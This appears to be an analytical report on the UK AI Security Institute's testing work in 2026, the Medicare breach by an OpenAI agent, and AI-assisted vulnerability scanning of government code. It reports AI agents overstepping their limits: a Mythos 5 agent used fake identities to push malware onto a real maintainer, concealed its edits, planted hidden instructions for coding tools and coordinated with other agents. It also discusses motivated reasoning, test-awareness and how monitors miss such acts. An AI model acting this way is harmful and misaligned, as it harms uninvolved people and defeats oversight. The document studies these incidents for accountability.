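| Decision to release | Makes it | No power to stop it | No power to stop it |

The entry on safeguards is the easiest for Google to fill in. By 1 October it had already given vetted defenders a version of Argon without guardrails, so it would have had little reason to refuse one to a government laboratory.

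### Expertise, duplication and dependence

Few people can build a realistic cyber range or judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Two governments that share staff and methods can test more than either could alone. Joint testing also lets the developer set up secure access and answer technical questions only once, which matters when testing lasts a few days. Chris Fall, who was CAISI's director when it signed the May agreements, said the expanded collaborations "help us scale our work in the public interest at a critical moment".

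But some duplication is useful. If each government has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness, at least one of them will find it 84% of the time when they work independently, but only 60% of the time when they run identical tests and make the same mistakes. It makes sense for them to share access and results, but for each to design some tests that the other has not seen. The 2024 partnership allowed this because the institutes could share models without merging their evaluations.

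Dependence on the developer is harder to avoid. Google decides which version the Institute receives and when, and how much to reveal about the model's training. The Institute has also recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind, according to a progress report from February 2024. It could hardly have become competent so quickly without hiring from the companies, but its staff now test models built by former colleagues. This doesn't prove that the Institute has been lenient with Google, but it makes the lack of a published report on any Gemini model harder to dismiss.

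Isaac and Larter present outside partnerships as an important part of Google's safety work, and say Google is "deeply committed" to the Institute's aim of giving governments and the public a scientific understanding of AI's risks. Narayan responds to the worry about dependence by saying that the government must have the expertise to understand these risks for itself, "rather than relying solely on the companies developing them". The Institute has that expertise, but whether the public can benefit from it depends on how much of its work the Institute is free and willing to publish.

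The US government and the companies agreed on a weaker alternative at the end of September. Under the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump called "almost like a constitution", developers work with outside auditors to check their controls. TechSpot noted that the companies can apparently choose their own auditors and do not have to publish the findings. The Institute also relies on the companies' goodwill, but they do not choose or pay its staff.

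The institute also depends on the US government. In September the White House, not CAISI, asked companies to hold back new models, and the 2024 partnership did not prevent this. A good working relationship between the two groups of scientists is therefore no guarantee against decisions by more senior US officials.

The Institute also signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and took part in a meeting of an international network of testing bodies in Seoul in July. These partners can help it develop better tests and agree on how to measure risk, but they cannot supply unreleased models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

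## The July 2026 incident in the Institute's own tests

In late July 2026, AI agents that the Institute was running in a test of hacking skills took action on the live internet against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The Institute disclosed this on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and suspended its riskiest cyber tests until about 1 October.

### Ten runs out of 122

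The exercise compared a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted the ranges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. The Institute counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
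| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Institute called this "a small number of events", but they occurred in about one in five of Mythos 5's runs. That rate should be treated with some caution because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

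In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also contacted other people directly and planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools to pick up.

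The maintainer refused the code, and the Institute credited the maintainer with catching it. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had helped by warning that the code contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then tried to discredit him from another fake account, and he had no way of knowing that it was part of a British government test. Demir came across the malware while looking for a job, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

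In August the Institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. By 23 October it was saying there had been none. That is fair if harm means damaged systems or stolen data, but both Demir and the maintainer had to spend time dealing with the agent, as did GitHub, which hosts the project.

### Three days and one hour

The Institute's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

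An hour is quick, but it is measured from the alert. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, up to three days before anyone at the Institute knew about it. The alert also depended on one agent's use of Tor, and ordinary web traffic might not have been noticed. The Institute seems to have found most of the other cases only when staff reviewed all 122 runs.

### Why the agents had internet access

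The Institute had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so an agent tested without a connection may fail at something it could do for a criminal, and the government would underestimate the model.

The sites an agent needs for its tools are often places where real people work. One of them is GitHub, where the agent found its main target. No agent broke out of the sandbox, the closed environment that separates a test from the Institute's other systems. They did not need to, because they already had a route to the internet.

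The Institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had good reason to revisit it sooner. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On 23 July it published lessons from testing the monitors that AI companies use internally, yet its own cyber tests had no purpose-built monitoring of agents as they worked. In its defence, it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

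In a separate incident that month, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who said the most capable models may need completely isolated test environments. That would be difficult for the Institute, because the closed models it tests presumably run on their developers' servers. Testers could instead let an agent download from approved sites without being able to post anything, or have another AI model simulate the internet. But the more they restrict or simulate, the less the test resembles a real attack.

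### Whether the model knew its targets were real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for thinking so, the fault lay mostly with the Institute, which had built a fictional network and then connected it to the real world.

Institute researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited its summary, and let it continue in a simulation. They made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of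 scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest misunderstanding therefore explains little of what happened. The model also had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the model to carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to complete the task probably caused it, but their evidence is indirect because they lack information about the model's training.

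*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic did its own analysis and also judged the behaviour severe. Anthropic's judgement carries some weight because the company had an interest in blaming the test, whereas the Institute had an interest in blaming the model.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol fits what happened in July. Astra's figure is harder to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its output described the tool results as fabricated. It is also far above the 12% the Institute reported in September, so these rates evidently depend heavily on how the testers set up the scenarios.

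Anthropic's newer models made the attempt much less often. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from that suspicion.

### The pause and the new controls

The Institute promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC.

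The most important change was to internet access. The Institute had said in August that staff would have to justify each decision to connect an agent to the internet, and that it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, where it asked models to attack computers. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

The Institute also introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. In July this might have reduced the three days to minutes. But a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning may miss actions that the reasoning appears to justify. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident with Mythos 5 for this reason. A monitor that checks only actions, such as whether an agent is creating accounts on a public website, would be harder to mislead.

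The third change was to the design of the tests. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task look impossible to the agent without going out of scope. The Institute promised extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. These checks would not have prevented every case, since agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the Institute had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well. Clearer instructions help, as they did with Astra in September's simulations, but they are not enough. Mythos 5 attacked three times after being told not to, although the researchers had put that instruction in the summary and not in the prompt, where an agent would normally find it. The network controls therefore matter most. AISI (2026) took the same view on 23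 October, writing that test environments must prevent agents from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

The work was not finished when testing resumed. The Institute described it as a first phase that allowed "most evaluation activity" to restart, so some had to wait. In August it had also begun checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. That audit could show whether the behaviour first occurred in July, but no post on the Institute's blog up to late October was devoted to the results.

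An independent review, which the Institute had asked METR to carry out, was also outstanding. The Institute was still discussing its scope in August, and was still sharing the records with METR when Järviniemi and colleagues wrote up their investigation. Until METR reports, nearly everything the public knows about the causes comes from the organisation that designed the test and the company that built the model.

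Demanding cyber tests were running again by mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra attempted the Zero Energy range. The range had no internet access, which made a repeat of what happened in July much less likely.

### Criticism and the Institute's reply

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the Institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. An article in the Australian outlet Country News treated the incident as evidence of "the lax state of safeguards" in the testing of agents, which AI companies were marketing as the future of business. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly pointed to gaps in monitoring and containment.

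Others focused on how the models behaved. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*), presumably after genies that grant wishes in ways the wisher didn't want. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agent had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

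When Reuters asked about the incident, the Institute pointed to its report and declined to comment further. In the report, it argued in its defence that open internet access and disabled classifiers were common practice in frontier testing, that it had found the behaviour through its own procedures, and that it exists to uncover such behaviour "in a controlled evaluation".

The point about common practice is fair, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own shortly before. The claim of control is much weaker, because an evaluation is not controlled if its agents can spend days trying to deceive strangers without the testers noticing. The Institute did learn something important about Mythos 5, but by accident, and people who had never agreed to take part bore the risk.

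The Institute handled the disclosure better than the test. Within a week it had published the number of runs, named the models and listed its own mistakes. The Institute does not sell models, so it is unlikely to have publicised the incident to show off how powerful the models were. Some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of doing that with their own incidents, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

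By October the questions were broader. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the Institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

### What the pause means for the minister's claim

Narayan announced the testing of Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October, less than two weeks after the Institute had resumed most of its evaluations. Muncaster blamed American restrictions for the earlier gap, but the Institute's own pause also limited what it could do in August and September. Even if Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, the Institute could not have run its highest-risk cyber tests on it. Washington's request therefore reduced the Institute's testing that month somewhat less than it seemed from the argument over access.

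The Institute continued some testing during the pause, including of GPT-6 Astra. Narayan's "rigorous evaluations" of Argon could likewise have covered biology, chemistry, safeguards and many cyber tasks. His statement does not show that Argon had undergone the most dangerous cyber tests, which had only just become possible again. The wording was not the minister's alone, since the Institute and the NCSC jointly issued the Cabinet Office press release that made nearly the same claim.

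The follow-up investigation does support Narayan's wider claim that the Institute had access to the latest models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber classifiers off and could read all of the models' written reasoning. Ordinary customers do not get that access, so Anthropic must have been cooperating again. The Institute published its first account on 23 October, so it probably had both models at about the time Narayan spoke. Anthropic had already released them by then, so this access does not show whether the Institute would get the company's next model before launch.

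## The warning that AI agents will breach UK cyber defences

In a speech at Imperial College on 12 October, Narayan said, "It seems likely, if not inevitable, that our own cyber defences will be breached," according to a news agency story published by Rediff, *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). He was talking about an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government health statistics website.

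### What Narayan predicted

The sentence does not mention AI, who will breach the defences, when, or how badly. Journalists filled these gaps in different ways. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) and *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) describe a breach of British defences in general. The Guardian's story, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026), reported that Narayan expected an AI-driven attack like the one on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Woollacott described a "major" attack of that kind. The least faithful version is Ingham's (2026) headline, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*, which replaces "likely" with "inevitable".

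On the general reading, the warning adds almost nothing, because British defences clearly failed fairly often before anyone worried about AI agents. The NCSC's 200 or so nationally significant incidents a year come to about four a week, though not all of them were breaches. The narrower reading fits the speech better, because the Australian case was the minister's reason for concern. But "major" is a strange word for that case, since no personal medical records are known to have been accessed, as Narayan himself said.

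The coverage also mixes two different risks. The Cabinet Office summarised this part of the speech as a warning about the consequences of "failures or malicious use" of increasingly autonomous systems. Malicious use means people using AI tools to carry out attacks, while a failure here means an agent causing a breach that nobody intended. The two risks need separate evidence, because a rise in AI-assisted crime is weak evidence of how often a well-meant research task will end in a breach.

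Narayan's example was of a failure, but his later warning was mostly about malicious use. In an article about AI-fuelled attacks, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*, Stan (2026) reported that by 3 November Narayan was calling a serious cyber breach "extremely likely" and saying that public bodies and companies were not ready for one.

### The Medicare breach

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a public website where anyone can anonymously download figures on Australian health programmes. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. Narayan described the task as "benign" and said the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines. It then sought data it had no authority to see.

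Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the access happened on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The dates are 84 days apart but do not show when OpenAI found out, so some of the delay may be the time it took to notice the access. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

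The public heard about the breach two weeks later, on 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed with how slowly the company had disclosed it. His complaint was fair, but the Australian government had been slow too. Emails and text messages cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

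OpenAI and the Australian government agreed on the most important point, that they had no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, but they differed on some other points.

| | OpenAI's account | The Australian government's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the model read | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | Public and non-public files |
| Whether it wrote anything | Does not corroborate the claim | It wrote files to an internal server, according to Albanese |
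| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The first row comes from Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) and Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The row's two accounts may well be compatible, since a table of totals can be a non-public file.

The second row matters more. An agent that only reads a file it shouldn't see has broken a confidentiality rule, but one that can also write to an internal server might be able to change or damage something, even by accident. Investigators were still examining Albanese's claim in late September, so it should not yet count as fact.

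Novaknown argued that the rhetoric went beyond the established facts, because Albanese called the incident a "hack" although the site was largely public. That is a reasonable correction to some of the coverage, but the incident was not trivial, because the agent entered a closed part of the site even though the public part was full of the kind of data it was looking for. Government departments in many countries, including Britain, publish statistics through similar websites.

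It is also unclear how far the agent got beyond Medicare. Hollingworth reported on 24 September that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised. Narayan cited the Australian government in his 12 October speech, saying there was "no evidence of wider compromise". The later statement is probably more reliable, although a minister repeating another government's assurance is not further evidence for it.

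The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen here?* (2026) called this the first publicly reported breach of a government website by an AI agent. The qualification "publicly reported" matters because Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and a less open developer might have kept quiet.

### Other agents that reached real systems

Medicare was one of several such cases. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or access keys left where others could find them.

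Anthropic's four incidents came from the mistaken internet connection, and in them Claude had good reason to think its targets were invented. A developer can prevent a repeat fairly easily by checking the connection, and much the same is true of the Institute's own incident in July.

These cases are weaker evidence for Narayan's prediction than they look, because the agents were taking part in security evaluations. A company that uses an agent to book travel or compile statistics does not ask it to break into computer systems. The Medicare agent was doing an ordinary research task, so its case is much more relevant to the agents that people will use at work, but it is only one case.

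The agents' use of basic methods also makes the cases more worrying. Finding a working password on a public page takes persistence more than skill, and much cheaper models are persistent too, including open-weight models that no government tests before release. If agents had needed rare skills to get into real systems, only the best models would pose this risk, and the Institute could look for it before release.

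### People who attack with AI

The evidence on deliberate attacks is stronger, and it changed quickly during the autumn. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Software makers then released patches at a record rate. But as late as 22 September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

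The day before, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had explained why he expected a breach. In his view, attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker mostly has technical problems to solve, and he loses little if his agent crashes the machine it is attacking. A hospital or a pensions office cannot risk crashing its own systems, so it has to move more slowly even when it has the better model.

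Two months later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

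The timing fits the Institute's estimate of how far open models lag, by which they would have matched Anthropic's first Mythos model by about the autumn, but this is only suggestive. "A marked rise" is also vague, and some of the increase may have come from investigators finding more signs of AI because they had started looking for them. An AI-assisted attack that uses familiar methods can look much like an ordinary one.

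That month, the head of the NCSC also warned in *Cyber chief* that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blamed years of underinvestment, which it called "tech on the cheap", for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. The NCSC's longer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers AI-enabled threats over roughly the same period, up to 2028.

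This forecast is about attacks, and an attack on a power company may fail or reach only its office computers. It is also about people who mean to do harm, so it doesn't support the prediction that an agent will get into a British system by accident, as one did in Australia.

The NCSC had a reason to emphasise the threat, since it was calling for urgent investment. But its analysts draw on classified intelligence that outside critics lack, and the agency is unlikely to have stressed that the attacks were unoriginal if it only wanted to frighten people.

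### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Within days of the NCSC's report, attackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), one of the largest departments in the British government, which pays state pensions and benefits. The DWP took its online services down as a precaution on 26 November, and they were still offline on 1 December, although payments continued, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*.

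Reports differ on how far the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) succeeded. McKeon (2026), in *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*, called it an "attempted hack", while The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks amid DWP hack* (2026) called it "a major breach". Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, said he did not believe anyone's personal data had been compromised, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *В Британії*.

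The department shut the services down itself, so the disruption the public saw was partly the result of its own caution and does not prove that the attackers got far.

The role of AI is just as uncertain. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", but later in the same answer he said the government was confirming it. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack alone, and Downing Street said only that the signs suggested AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, because attackers have used fast automated tools for decades. Burnham may have known more than he could say in public.

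In either case the attack was deliberate, as the department confirmed. It therefore supports Narayan's November statement about a serious breach much better than his October statement about Medicare. The education secretary, Lucy Powell, refused to speculate on whether Russia was responsible, and expected such attacks to become "potentially more frequent".

### How far the evidence supports "likely"

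Serious attacks on Britain were already becoming more common before AI played much part in them. Jarnecki (2025) noted that "highly significant" incidents, which seriously affect the government, the public or the economy, rose by 50% in the NCSC's 2025 review. The NCSC's chief executive said hostile states were behind 75% of cyber attacks on UK infrastructure (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). Those states have skilled hackers and would go on attacking without AI. Cheap models probably make more difference to criminals who could not previously afford such skills.

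A prediction that a breach will happen somewhere in a country is also much more likely to come true than the same prediction about a single organisation. If each of 300 public bodies independently had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the probability of at least one breach would be about 95%. The minister could therefore be right that Britain was almost certain to suffer a breach, even though each body was unlikely to suffer one.

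The real chance may well be higher than 1%. A senior government cyber security official told a UK parliamentary committee that the public sector faces "critically high" risks and has "extremely low levels of resilience". Official reviews had found the same in 2025. The testimony and reviews are better evidence than the survey of MPs that *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November, because most MPs have no special knowledge of cyber security. A House of Lords committee had also criticised the government's preparations.

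The NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Security agencies generally use that term for measures such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and removing access that people no longer need. If the NCSC is right, AI has not made breaches inevitable, and they are "likely" as much because of the state of British systems as because of the power of the models.

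But the finding covers only attacks that the NCSC noticed, and the best attacks are the hardest to notice. It also reflects the tools that attackers had in the autumn. The models that solved Zero Energy did not need a planted weakness, so good practice may offer less protection once attackers have models like those.

Repeated attempts also make a breach more likely. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, because a repaired flaw stays repaired however often someone tries to exploit it. But an attacker whose agent can try many different routes cheaply still gains more from persistence than one who has to pay people to try them.

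For deliberate attacks, "likely" is if anything too cautious. The case for an unintended breach is much weaker because it rests mainly on the Medicare incident. If there is one such incident in the world each year, and British public bodies own one in twenty of the government systems that an agent might breach this way, the chance of a British case in a year is about 5%. There would have to be about 14 incidents a year worldwide for a British case to be more likely than not.

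There could well be that many incidents. The Medicare agent was an experimental model inside OpenAI, and customers give released agents far more tasks than developers give experimental ones. An agent that oversteps once in ten million tasks will do so about once a day if people give it ten million tasks a day. However, developers put more controls on a product than on an experiment, and the newer models attacked outsiders much less often in the Institute's simulations. Narayan's prediction is reasonable for the next several years, but the public evidence in October did not show that an accidental breach was likely within months.

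The same precautions help against both risks. A website that properly separates its public files from its private ones will keep out a careless research agent as well as many criminals. After an accident, unlike a criminal attack, the developer has a record of what its agent did and can tell the owner. At present the developer largely decides when to do so, and the government was only considering whether to require reports of such incidents. If an agent had entered a British system on the day of Narayan's speech, and its developer had taken as long as OpenAI did to tell Australia, the owner would not have heard until 4 January 2027.

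## Using frontier AI to repair government systems

A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a system's owner, who can then try to repair them first. Teams across the British government tried this on their own code in 2026, and on 12 October Narayan announced that the work would expand. The trials give good evidence that frontier models find real flaws cheaply, but there is much less public evidence about how quickly departments repair them.

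### From a flaw to a repair

Programmers keep a program's code in a repository, which holds the current version and a record of every change. A model looking for flaws reads the repository, finds the places where outsiders can send data to the program, and follows that data through the code to see whether it could do damage. Older scanning tools mostly look for known mistakes, such as a password left in a file. They are quick and consistent, but they can easily miss a flaw that arises only when several harmless-looking pieces of code work together.

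*When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's case study of the first trials, describes a flaw of this kind in a repository behind an important digital service. Its programmers had set up the code-hosting site GitHub to start an automated process whenever someone posted a comment in a certain format on a proposed change. The process copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step executed that text, so an outsider could have made the government's automation run commands written in a comment. GitHub's protections against changes proposed by strangers did not apply because a comment had started the process. An attacker might have stolen the access keys available to the automation and used them to interfere with the code.

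After a model reports a flaw, an engineer checks that it is real and that an attacker could reach it. The team then ranks it by severity, because a department usually has more flaws than people to repair them. A programmer writes a fix and someone retests the system, ideally by repeating the original attack and checking that the service still works.

The government's teams organised the early steps in different ways. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had models investigate the results, including whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses to break in. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services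 into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. This helps the government, whose access to the newest American models had been in doubt, but attackers can also use the same cheaper models on the same public code.

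### The cost of false alarms

AI agents report possible flaws much faster than people can check them, so human checking is the first bottleneck. The AI Security Institute found this when it spent two weeks testing a copy of its own research platform, as it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The easiest method was to point a coding agent at the source code and ask for a security review. This produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many of the flaws were less serious than their labels suggested, some were impossible to exploit, and others were compromises the engineers had made deliberately. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, and this method ended up taking the most staff time.

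Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, 100 of them are real, and an engineer needs half an hour to check each report. Checking them all takes 500 hours, about three months of one person's work, and 450 of those hours are spent on false alarms. If a second model first removes 800 of the false alarms, the engineer needs only 100 hours. But the second model may also discard some reports of real flaws, and nobody would look at those again.

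The Institute got better results when it let an agent try to break into the copied platform, or had a security researcher steer the model and approve each action. Both methods uncovered a weakness that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost under £1,000. These methods took more effort to set up, but when an agent reaches the data, that proves the flaw is real.

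During the test, a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing the agent did, although a more advanced system flagged some of its more aggressive behaviour. A department that relies on a basic one might therefore miss a real attacker using the same methods.

The NCSC warned in May 2026 against rushing into this work. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, it advised organisations to ask first what they were trying to achieve, and said they would still need human expertise, a way to install fixes and a record of their systems. An organisation without these could pay for a long list of its own weaknesses that it couldn't act on and that would be valuable to an attacker.

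### The two pilots

The first pilot was a month of weekly hackathons in which staff from nine government organisations met in person and used frontier models to scan public code, with help from the Institute and the NCSC. The British government publishes new code by default, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further review. They also had good reason to start with public code because attackers can read it.

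The teams reported 407 findings, some of which would have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run commands on a government machine. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, not including the time of the staff who checked and repaired the code. At about the same time, a senior NCSC official said that models were finding flaws in government systems that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

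Some coverage overstated the repairs. When the results came out in June, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched" hundreds of flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre made the narrower claim that departments had fixed every critical weakness and patched the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable. Other measures already limited the danger from some of the rest. The Centre found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407 flaws.

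By October the government had run two pilots. Narayan told Parliament in his written statement that 18 departments had taken part, and that AI had helped to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 of their code repositories. The hackathons were evidently one of these pilots, since the Cabinet Office's press release links to the case study. If the total includes the hackathons' 407 findings, the second pilot added 945. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre had planned a second phase with more departments, more models and private code. The larger numbers fit that plan, but Narayan did not say whether any of the 548 repositories were private.

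The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the same figure as new on 1 December, seven weeks later and a few days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, called the work Project Dromos. The number of departments was again 18, so this was almost certainly the October count. The public therefore has no figure for what the programme has found since Narayan extended it.

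### Severity and coverage

Narayan didn't break down the 1,352 vulnerabilities by severity, so they could be a serious problem or a fairly minor one. One flaw that lets a stranger run commands on a government machine matters more than hundreds of minor configuration errors. The Cabinet Office called the vulnerabilities "potential", which could include false alarms, and said the pilots had helped "identify and fix" them. Narayan's word was "address", which could also cover flaws that a department reviewed and decided not to fix.

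Later in October, Narayan told the BBC that AI had found 500 previously unknown public-sector flaws, according to *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (Stan, 2026). If he meant the same pilots, departments already knew about more than 60% of the 1,352. The programme would still have been useful, since a department may need a push to repair a flaw it has known about for years, but finding those flaws would not have been the main obstacle to fixing them.

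It is also unclear how much of each department's code the pilots covered. They examined an average of about 30 repositories per department, but the government has not said how many those departments have. One department in the hackathons had hundreds of services to audit, so 30 repositories is probably a small part of what a large department runs. Public code had also been reviewed before publication, so private code may well contain more flaws per repository, although these are harder for attackers to find without the source.

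Lojo (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* that in November an outside researcher found more than 100 serious flaws in British government code. The pilots either had not reached that code or had scanned it and left serious flaws in it.

The government could estimate how many flaws its scans miss by having two teams examine the same repositories independently. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has then found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is about 200. Together the teams have found 140, so they have missed about 60. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. This estimate would be a much better guide to the safety of government code than the number of flaws found so far.

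### Fifty days and eight days

In his speech, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses "from 50 days to just eight", as Muncaster reported. This is the Vulnerability Monitoring Service, which is separate from the AI pilots. It scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies for around 1,000 kinds of weakness, using commercial tools and its own. According to the Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service*, staff and software sort the results, alert the owner and help with the repair. The service is free to public bodies. Because it scans systems from the outside, it would not normally find a flaw deep in a department's private code.

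The fall in the median repair time from 50 days to eight applies only to flaws in the domain name system, the internet's address book, according to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, published in February 2026. An attacker can use such a flaw to redirect visitors from a government website to a fake one. The median for other flaws fell from 53 days to 32. Repairing an address record often means correcting one entry, while repairing a flaw in code may require new code and testing. Thirty-two days is therefore a better guide to how long departments will take to fix the flaws that frontier models find.

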